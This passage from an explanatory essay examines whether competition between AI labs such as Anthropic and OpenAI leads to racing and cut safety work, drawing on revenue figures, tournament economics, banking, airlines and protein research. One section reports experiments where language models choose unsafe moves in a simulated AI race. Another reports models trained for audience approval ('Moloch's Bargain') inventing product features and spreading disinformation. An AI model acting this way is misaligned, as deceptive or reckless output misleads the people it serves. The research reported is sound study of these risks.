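| Micron (memory chips) and Sandisk (data storage) | about −5% |
| AMD (AI chips) | −4% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −3.3% |
| US technology sector | −1.67% |
| S&P 500, a broad index of US shares | −0.48% |
| US communication services sector | +2.79% |

Shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were separating companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. This suggests investors were reacting to the prospect of lower spending, so a warning of danger with no call to slow down might have had a different effect.

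Economists would normally use an event study, which compares a share's price change on the day with the change expected from the market's overall movement. If Nvidia usually moved twice as far as the S&P 500, the market's fall would account for about 1 percentage point of Nvidia's 3.3 per cent drop, leaving 2.3 points to explain. An analyst would then check how often Nvidia moves that much on ordinary days, and repeat the exercise for many warnings. One Monday is not enough evidence, especially since oil prices and bond yields were also rising that day and traders expected the US central bank to raise interest rates that week.

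The figures also exclude the companies whose leaders gave the warnings, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares. SoftBank, which invests in OpenAI, is the closest listed substitute, and the fall in its shares is evidence against the idea that such warnings please a lab's investors. But SoftBank has many other holdings, and news that OpenAI had postponed its share sale came out around the same time.

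Anthropic's prospectus, the document describing the company to potential shareholders, is another kind of evidence. Nolan quotes its warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing and 50,400 in that of the quantum computing company Quantinuum.

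The length of the risk section is a poor sign of salesmanship, though, because the law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and a company that has disclosed a danger is harder to sue for hiding it. How the prospectus presents the danger matters more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger "quite a lot" and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If Anthropic's managers thought that fear sold shares, they would probably have emphasized the danger.

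Anthropic seems to think that the promise of powerful AI attracts investors. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan in its prospectus as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Amodei gave the same process as his first reason for slowing down. The prospectus presents it as an opportunity, while his essay treats it mainly as a danger. An investor who read both would learn that Anthropic expects its models to become extremely capable.

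To separate the effects of these two messages, researchers could show each investor one of four descriptions of the same lab, chosen at random, and ask how much they would invest. The first description would be plain, the second would add that the lab's models can do research as well as human experts, the third would instead add that the lab might lose control of its models, and the fourth would include both claims. Suppose investors offered an average of $100 after the plain description, $140 after the claim about ability, $85 after the warning and $120 after both. The lab would raise more by making both claims than by making neither, but it would raise the most by describing its models' ability and leaving out the danger.

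## How much the winner takes in AI

Most of the race models give all or nearly all of the prize to whoever finishes first. In AI that may be true of some prizes but not others. Companies compete for this year's sales, and also to become a platform that other businesses build on and can't easily leave. Some also hope for a decisive lead in research, which a lab might gain if its AI took over the work of building better AI. No lab has fully automated its research yet, so the fact that two labs share today's sales is weak evidence about such a lead.

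### What concentrates a market and what spreads it

Economies of scale favour large AI labs because training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose training costs $10 billion and serving each customer costs $50 a year. A lab with 100 million customers spends $150 on each in the first year, while a lab with 500 million spends $70 and can profit at a price that would lose the smaller lab money. Anthropic's accounts fit this pattern. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure costs fell from 1,056 per cent of revenue in 2023 to 160 per cent in 2025 and 48 per cent in the first half of 2026.

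Success in AI can also lead to more success. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better AI. Customers may also supply useful data, since a lab that sees where its model fails can train the next one to do better. Network effects, which make a product more useful to each person as more people join, matter less in AI than in social networks, because a chatbot answers just as well if nobody else in the office uses it.

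Switching costs keep customers from leaving. Suppose a bank pays one lab $10 million a year and a rival offers an equally good model for $8 million. Moving would save the bank $2 million a year. If the move takes $5 million of engineers' time, the bank needs two and a half years to recover that, and it may stay because prices could change again before then. If the move costs $100,000, the bank recovers it in under three weeks.

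Copying works against concentration. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that 5 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, and that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation. Revenue in those months was $33.2 billion, so this came to about $1.7 to $2.3 billion, some of it probably from rivals using Anthropic's models to catch up.

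### Sales up to late 2026

The labs usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The two leaders changed places within about fifteen months.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | about $5.5 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | about $21 billion |
| Spring 2026 | $30 billion | $24 billion |
| August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion |
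| Autumn 2026 | $81 billion (31 October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |

The figures up to August come from You and Bye, except the spring figures, which come from SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue*. OpenAI's first two figures are the labs' combined revenue minus Anthropic's. Anthropic's latest figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and OpenAI's comes from The Wall Street Journal. According to SaaStr, Anthropic overtook OpenAI while spending a quarter as much on training.

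The columns are not quite comparable, because when a customer buys through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and OpenAI counts only the part it keeps. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's method would cut Anthropic's August figure by 6 to 10 per cent, leaving Anthropic $19 to $21 billion ahead. Using Anthropic's method for both companies narrows the gap much more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, still put OpenAI at about $70 billion on 26 November, counting partners' sales in full. If OpenAI's spring figure needed a similar adjustment, it would have been about $34 billion, and Anthropic would have taken the lead a few months later than the table suggests.

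OpenAI lost first place in sales. The State of AI, an industry newsletter, estimated that OpenAI took in $7 to $8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $11.5 billion for Anthropic, even though OpenAI had roughly twenty times as many users. If network effects were strong in this market, a lead that large in users should have been very hard to overcome.

The market is still highly concentrated. The company in second place earns tens of billions of dollars a year, while You and Bye put every other dedicated model developer outside the top two below $1 billion a year as of late 2025 or 2026. (This excludes Google, which has many other businesses.) Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

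Much of the leading lab's revenue goes to the owners of the chips it uses, so high revenue does not guarantee a profit. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and then lost $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion. It lost money partly because it had rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs more than booking years ahead.

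### Customers who don't buy the best model

The lead in quality has changed hands even more often than the lead in sales. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each held first place at some point between March 2024 and February 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the same model score on Parekh's scoreboard.

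Followers can also catch up quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware could download and run. It matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), and OpenAI charged $60. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average.

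Prices for a given level of ability have fallen steeply. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $2.50 for GPT-4o, a better model, in October 2024. By June 2026, some companies were worrying about their AI bills, and Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, thought some open models were just as good. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), he calls the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential".

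Yet many customers pay a premium. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that gives developers access to models from many suppliers. In August 2026 it found that Anthropic received 65 per cent of the spending for 30 per cent of the tokens, so an average Anthropic token cost about 4.3 times as much as an average token from anyone else. People who choose a gateway presumably want to be able to switch suppliers, so they may shop around more than most.

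Not all of Anthropic's customers want its strongest model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, cites July 2026 billing data from Ramp, a provider of company credit cards. Anthropic's strongest model, the expensive Fable 5, had 8 per cent of spending, while Opus 4.8 had 28 per cent. A lab can therefore have the best model and still lose much of the market to models that are good enough, including its own.

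### A position that lasts

Customers who can leave at any time are worth less to investors than customers who can't. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, says Anthropic still has to embed itself so deeply in its customers' work that switching becomes almost impossible. Huxiu's figures fit that view, since 83 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from usage charges, which customers can cut by using less. Fried adds that many customers make no multi-year commitment.

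Anthropic's net revenue retention seems to point the other way. The company reported a figure of about 900 per cent as of 30 September 2026, which means that customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But use of AI was growing explosively, and customers who spend far more can still be free to leave. A weak period is a better test of loyalty. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models were weaker than OpenAI's for a time in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 per cent that quarter, compared with 144 per cent the quarter before. Customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers, though much of their new spending may have gone elsewhere.

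The companies that own the platform may not be AI labs. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through its cloud partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, rent it computers, sell its models and compete with it. A customer who buys through one of them can often change models without changing supplier, which weakens the lab's hold on the customer and strengthens the cloud company's. Microsoft's own multi-model harness has the same effect.

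### A decisive lead in research

The winner could still take nearly everything if AI starts to improve itself. Suppose that lab A automates its research three months before lab B, and that this makes research ten times as fast. By the time B reaches the same point, A has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old speed. B then speeds up too and needs three months to cover that ground. A is still three months ahead, but the gap in ability is ten times as large as it was.

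Such a gap could be decisive if A used those three months to win over B's customers, buy up chips or gain military power. It would matter much less if B could copy A's model or hire A's staff. The speed-up might also be far smaller than tenfold, because ten times as many ideas are of limited use without more chips to test them on.

Most evidence so far concerns the early stages of automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. The company adds that AI can't yet build its own successor and won't inevitably become able to. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had been doubling roughly every month. Both figures measure activity. A lab could write eight times as much code without making discoveries any faster,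 and heavy use of agents shows that researchers find them worth trying but doesn't show how much they speed up the work.

In its amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress attributable to AI. Anthropic made this forecast with shares to sell, but it was also giving notice that extra safety duties may soon apply to it.

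No lab has a monopoly on AI chips either. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. A lab that fell behind could in principle rent more of this compute, but so could the leader, which would probably find it easier to borrow the money. Nobody has yet seen whether an automated lab pulls away from its rivals or they stay close behind, as they have so far.

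### Acting as if one company will win

Firms respond to the prize they expect, which may differ from the actual prize. Suppose two labs will split $200 billion of profit, with $120 billion going to the one that finishes first and $80 billion to the other. A lab that could raise its chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 per cent would gain $8 billion on average. If it wrongly believed that the winner would take all $200 billion, it would expect to gain $40 billion, and would accept five times as much cost or risk for the same improvement.

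Some of what Anthropic has told investors fits that belief. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Karpf notes that Anthropic also advertises a potential market of $30 trillion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (June 2026) similarly said that the first lab to go public would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff.

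If investors expect one winner, they give the most money to whichever lab is ahead, which can then outbid the others for chips, so the belief can partly make itself true. There were signs of this in mid-2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that a funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's shares were said to be in less demand. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, in what Ingram's *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (2026) calls the largest share sale in history.

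But OpenAI recovered. Parekh's scoreboard of 26 November puts Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Investors may value the two almost equally because they expect them to share the market, or because they expect one to end up worth about $2.4 trillion and the other nothing, but can't tell which. Once both companies are listed, their share prices could help settle this. Good news about one lab's models should lower the other's share price if investors expect a single winner, but might leave it unchanged or even raise it if they expect a shared market.

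Some companies behave as though there will be several winners. Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents computing power to Anthropic in a deal that Fried says could reach $3.1 billion a month. If SpaceX were sure that the first lab to automate research would take everything, it would have a strong reason to keep those chips for itself, unless it had given up on being first. But either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take the chips back if it came to think the race was nearly decided.

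Contracts can keep a lab racing even if its managers no longer want to. By 10 November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and related infrastructure. That is about eleven times its yearly revenue run rate. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, or roughly $108 billion a year, which is more than its current sales. Fried notes that its computing contracts require minimum payments however little it uses. Some of the commitments may be cancellable, like the SpaceX deal, but Anthropic must keep growing quickly to pay for the rest, even if it never expects to be the only winner.

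## Whether people and firms gamble more when they compete

### Gambling from behind

As in the village baking contest, a single prize gives a competitor who is likely to lose a reason to gamble, and the strength of that reason depends on how far behind the competitor is. Suppose a firm trails its rival by 10 points with one move left, and the rival has already finished. The firm can take a sure gain of 5 points or a gamble with an even chance of gaining or losing 15. A firm paid for each point would take the sure gain, because the gamble averages zero. But a firm competing for a single prize does better to gamble, because the sure gain would still leave it behind and the gamble wins half the time.

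If the same firm were 10 points ahead, it would always win by taking the sure gain and would lose half the time by gambling. It should refuse the gamble even if the good outcome were worth 150 points, because it can't do better than first place. A firm 4 points behind would also play safe, since the sure 5 points would be enough to win. A firm 20 points behind would lose either way. Firms therefore have the most reason to gamble when they are too far behind to catch up through steady work but close enough to catch up with a lucky break.

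Weightlifters announce the weight before each attempt, so researchers can see how much risk they take. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that lifters just behind the leaders took the largest risks, while those at the top or far down the ranking took smaller ones.

Most firms compete over more than one round, so a firm must also consider how a gamble would affect its later position. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, models a race with no fixed end in which each player repeatedly chooses between a steady technology and an erratic one. Under certain conditions, the leader chooses the steady technology and the laggard the erratic one. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, get a similar result when the players' choices affect how much the gap between them fluctuates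 but not how it moves on average.

The result depends on what a lead is worth. In Cabral and Anderson's model, a player earns more the further ahead it is, but its earnings have an upper and a lower limit. Suppose a firm earns 1 when it is 20 points behind, 2 when 10 behind, 5 when level, 8 when 10 ahead and 9 when 20 ahead. If a firm that is 10 behind gambles on moving 10 points either way, it earns 1 or 5, an average of 3, which is better than its present 2. A firm that is 10 ahead would earn 5 or 9 from the same gamble, an average of 7, which is worse than its present 8.

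Cabral and Anderson also give a condition under which both players gamble when neither is far ahead, so that one of them soon pulls away. A close race could therefore be riskier than one with a clear leader, even though neither player is desperate.

A laggard can also gamble by doing something different from the leader. Suppose the leader's method has a 60 per cent chance of success. A laggard that copies the method succeeds only when the leader does, so it never overtakes. If it tries an unrelated method with a 40 per cent chance, there is a 16 per cent chance that it succeeds and the leader fails. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, shows that a laggard will accept a less promising path for this reason, and that the leader's advantage then tends to grow. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, which models two firms developing an invention in two stages,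 also finds that the follower is more likely to take the riskier path when both paths need the same effort on average.

These models don't include decisions about safety. A company that skips a month of testing gains a month for certain and adds a separate risk of an accident. That month is useful to a laggard if it closes the gap, but just as useful to a leader whose lead is shorter than a month. The theory of choosing variance therefore predicts who will try strange ideas better than it predicts who will cut safety.

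### A race game with a safe and an unsafe move

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han directly tested the choice between speed and safety in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either a safe move, worth 1 step, or an unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps. If both chose the safe move, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose the unsafe move, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

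The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 60 per cent cap, for example, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

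The rules imply these average earnings for players who never change their move:

| Cap on the risk | Safe against a safe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

With a 10 per cent cap, the unsafe player always does better. With the higher caps, players do best by matching their rival. But players can also mix safe and unsafe moves, and a single unsafe move beats a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent cap, one unsafe move carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback and gives average earnings of about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe. Even with the highest cap, players therefore have a strong reason to make an unsafe move.

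Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. The first was that players would make the unsafe move less often with the 90 per cent cap than with the 60 per cent cap, but they made it about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. The second was that players' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six coin-toss gambles, would predict unsafe play.

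The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after people did not behave as their model had predicted. Players in that group chose the unsafe move 64 per cent of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that controlled for players' sex, age, nationality and taste for risk. Besides having a different cap, the 10 per cent group had a larger share of players from South Africa (69 per cent, compared with 34 per cent in the other two groups).

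The paper's main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their rival had just done so. When a player's own last move was safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. This is the best-supported result, but it is weaker in the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.3, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Part of the pattern may therefore reflect reckless pairs rather than players copying each other.

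The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, a player who was further ahead was less likely to switch to an unsafe move. That result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players who had just moved unsafely while their rival moved safely made slightly more unsafe moves when they were ahead. The rules also gave players who were far behind an extra reason to move unsafely. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the higher earnings from unsafe moves at no risk.

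Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks when they compete than when they work alone. Researchers could test this by having some players face the same moves and setbacks without a rival and win the prize for covering a fixed distance. A setback also harmed only the winner, who lost money, whereas the main fear about AI is that one company's gamble will harm everybody.

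Older tournament experiments varied how competitive the contest was. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, these experiments show that people often take more risk when a contest is closer to winner-take-all or when they are unlikely to win, but the effect depends on the contest's rules, the person's standing, and earlier wins or losses.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 the same two researchers and a larger team had AI models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move least often, 17 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite most often, 83 per cent. The figure was 56 per cent for humans, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

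The rival's last move best predicted what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while GPT-5-nano's moves depended more on the gap between the players. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it led. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about 85 per cent of the time whatever its position. Neither model played unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose.

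A short instruction had a larger effect than any of these factors. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents make competitive decisions, the agents' recklessness may depend more on the wording of their instructions than on the state of the race.

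It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The team tested this on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out expected earnings correctly only 17 per cent. A model that can't calculate what a move is worth may choose it because of the word "safe" or "unsafe".

### Training models to win an audience

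El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for approval instead of speed. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. A simulated audience of twenty people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented and chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions and, in one of their two methods, also on the audience's comments.

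The trained models usually beat the originals and usually made false claims more often, despite instructions to be truthful. In one pitch for a watch case, a model invented a silicone material that wasn't in the product description. The table gives results for training with the audience's comments.

| Task and model | Contests won against the original model | Fault | Messages with the fault before training | After training |
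|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

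The paper's summary uses relative changes, which look more dramatic than absolute ones. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 per cent boost in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The 14 per cent rise amounts to about three extra misleading pitches among 1,024 products. The rise in disinformation is larger, from about 17 posts to 49. Some of the pairs also combine results from different models. For example, the summary sets Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation.

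The trained version of Llama also did better with real people, who preferred its pitches to the original version's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. Misleading pitches became only 0.3 percentage points more common, so even if every extra one had turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only about a twentieth of the gain in the simulated contests. A seller who filtered out misleading pitches could probably keep most of the extra sales.

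The experiment shows what can happen when a company trains a model to please an audience, and competition gives companies a reason to do this. It doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the model was mostly competing with its own alternative drafts. A monopolist who wanted to sell more watch cases could train a model the same way and get the same false claims.

### Fund managers who are behind at midyear

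Evidence from real industries covers larger stakes and longer periods, although researchers can rarely assign competition at random. Mutual funds come closest to the simple example of a firm that is 10 points behind. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that new money tends to flow to the funds that rank highest over the calendar year. Managers who earn fees on the money they manage gain much more by reaching the top than they lose by slipping from the middle to the bottom. A manager who is behind in June therefore has a reason to take more risk.

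Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 American growth funds between 1976 and 1991 and found that funds losing at midyear increased the volatility of their returns more than those winning. According to an account of the research in strategy+business, the pattern was much stronger in the most recent years.

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the analysis with daily returns, and the pattern disappeared. The earlier study had estimated each fund's volatility from a few monthly returns. A fund's returns on successive days are often related, which can distort such estimates enough to look like a change in behaviour. Jans and Otten (2005), in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, describe the counterargument that monthly tests are more reliable when daily returns are related. They also cite work by Taylor in which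 winning funds gamble more than losing ones.

Taylor's result makes sense if leaders expect laggards to gamble. A leading fund can protect its position by buying the same risky shares as the fund behind it, because the two will then rise or fall together. Some trailing managers avoid large bets because they might lose their jobs if the bets fail. Trailing managers do have an incentive to gamble, but economists have struggled to show that it outweighs the other incentives, even though the industry publishes its results every day.

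### Banks with less to lose

The best-known argument that competition causes recklessness comes from banking. A banking licence is valuable when few rivals hold one, and a bank that fails loses its licence. Michael Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that this value, called the charter value, used to keep American banks careful. Deposit insurance had removed another restraint, because insured customers had no reason to leave a risky bank. When new laws and new competitors reduced the value of a licence, owners had less to lose by taking risks.

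Suppose a gamble is equally likely to earn a bank's owners 10 or to bankrupt the bank, leaving the insurer to repay the depositors. If the bank's licence is worth 30, the owners expect to gain 5 and lose 15, so they decline. If competition cuts the licence's value to 4, they expect to gain 5 and lose only 2, so they accept. Klein and Leffler similarly argue that thin margins make a reputation less worth protecting, but in the bank's case the insurer pays for the damage.

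Keeley compared large American banks by the ratio of their market value to the value of their assets. Banks with higher ratios held more capital to absorb losses and paid less interest on large deposits that were not fully insured, which suggests depositors thought them safer. The comparison supports the argument but doesn't settle it, because investors also pay more for banks that are safe or well run for other reasons.

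Boyd and De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, pointed out that borrowers choose risks too. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans. A business that must pay 12 per cent interest instead of 6 keeps less of the profit from a safe project, so it has more reason to try a risky one and default if the project fails. More competition lowers interest rates, which makes borrowers safer and can make banks safer too. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, later found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure in the United States and in a large group of developing countries.

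Both effects can operate at once. In *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) note that lower interest rates also reduce the income from borrowers who repay, which banks need to cover their losses. In their model, adding competitors to a market with very few banks can make failure less likely, but adding more eventually makes it more likely. Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2013) tested these ideas on Spanish banks in *How Does Competition Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* They found some support for this pattern when they measured competition by market concentration. When they used banks' power to charge more than their costs instead, the results for loans fitted Keeley's view better.

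### Airlines short of money

Airlines are a closer match for safety investment, because a carrier can save money this year by spending less on maintenance and training. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the relationship was strongest among smaller carriers. Golbe's earlier study, *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986), found no clear link.

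But a badly managed airline may lose money and neglect its aircraft even if it has no rivals, so low profit does not necessarily mean strong competition. After the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, competition became much fiercer, but accident rates kept falling. Rose (1992) reviewed this evidence in *Fear of Flying?* and found no sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous overall.

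The government had freed prices but kept its safety rules and inspectors. Airlines also have strong reasons of their own to prevent crashes, which destroy their aircraft, kill their staff and frighten their customers. Aircraft were improving too, which could have hidden some harm from competition. The record therefore shows that an industry can become far more competitive and safer at the same time, but it doesn't prove that rivalry had no effect on safety.

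### Scientists afraid of being scooped

The strongest evidence that racing lowers quality comes from structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so each team must decide how long to keep improving its work while another may be about to publish. Hill and Stein (2025) studied these decisions in *Race to the Bottom*, using records from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data.

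They first estimated how important each protein would have looked beforehand by predicting its future citations from facts such as the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins near the top of this scale with those near the bottom. The promising ones were about 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished work on them more than two months sooner, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

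Important proteins might be harder to solve, but when Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the protein, the difference in quality shrank by only about a tenth. Their better test uses publicly funded structural genomics groups, whose mission was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists, so they had much less reason to care who came first. The quality of their work fell less on important proteins than other scientists' work did, which difficulty alone would not explain. The difference suggests that competition lowered the quality of important structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and sped them up by more than four months.

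Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several sciences. They randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Researchers who thought it was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Unlike the race game, this experiment varied competition, but it recorded only what scientists said they would do.

Scientists may rush more than they need to. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the penalty for losing one of these races. According to a summary by iSchools, an association of information schools, the losing project was nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal. The 877 structural biologists they surveyed overestimated both the penalty for being scooped and the chance of it, which they put at 27 per cent on average. People can therefore behave as if a contest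 were winner-take-all when the loser still does fairly well.

Other teams eventually solved the same proteins again, which recovered most of the lost quality. The main harm was the cost of repeating the work, which Hill and Stein estimate at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

### When rivalry makes people less careful

Rivalry seems most likely to reduce care when a small difference in timing changes the reward and outsiders can't easily tell careful work from hurried work. Both conditions held in structural biology. Airline passengers can't judge maintenance either, but inspectors can, and they enforce a minimum standard. Having little to lose adds to the danger, as with Keeley's banks and Rose's unprofitable airlines. In theory, being behind also encourages recklessness, but the evidence from funds and the race game is too mixed to show that laggards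 are usually more reckless.

AI development has more in common with structural biology than with the other industries. Labs work partly in secret, compete to release a capability first, and can shorten their checks without customers noticing immediately. But no frontier lab builds the same models as the others without caring who finishes first, so AI lacks a comparison like the structural genomics groups, and the effect of racing is much harder to measure. Biologists could also fix a poor structure by repeating the experiment, which would not have been possible if the first mistake had been a catastrophe.

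Charter value restrains a bank because the bank can keep its licence by being careful. Anthropic and OpenAI are each worth more than a trillion dollars, but that gives them a reason to be careful only if care makes them more likely to keep their position. Suppose a careful lab has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its position, while a reckless one has a 95 per cent chance of holding off its rivals but also a 10 per cent chance of ruining itself in an accident. The reckless lab keeps its position about 86 per cent of the time, so care is the better choice. Now suppose rivals are so close that the careful lab has only a 30 per cent chance of holding them off and the reckless one has a 50 per cent chance, with the same risk of an accident. The reckless lab then keeps its position 45 per cent of the time, so recklessness is better. Neither result depends on how much the lab is worth.

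## Whether competition has cut safety work at AI companies

AI labs have much the same reason to rush as structural biologists, but that doesn't prove any of them has cut safety work. The clearest evidence is in the labs' own safety policies, because the labs publish each version and usually explain what they changed.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if a model was about to reach a new level of dangerous capability before the safeguards for that level were ready. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

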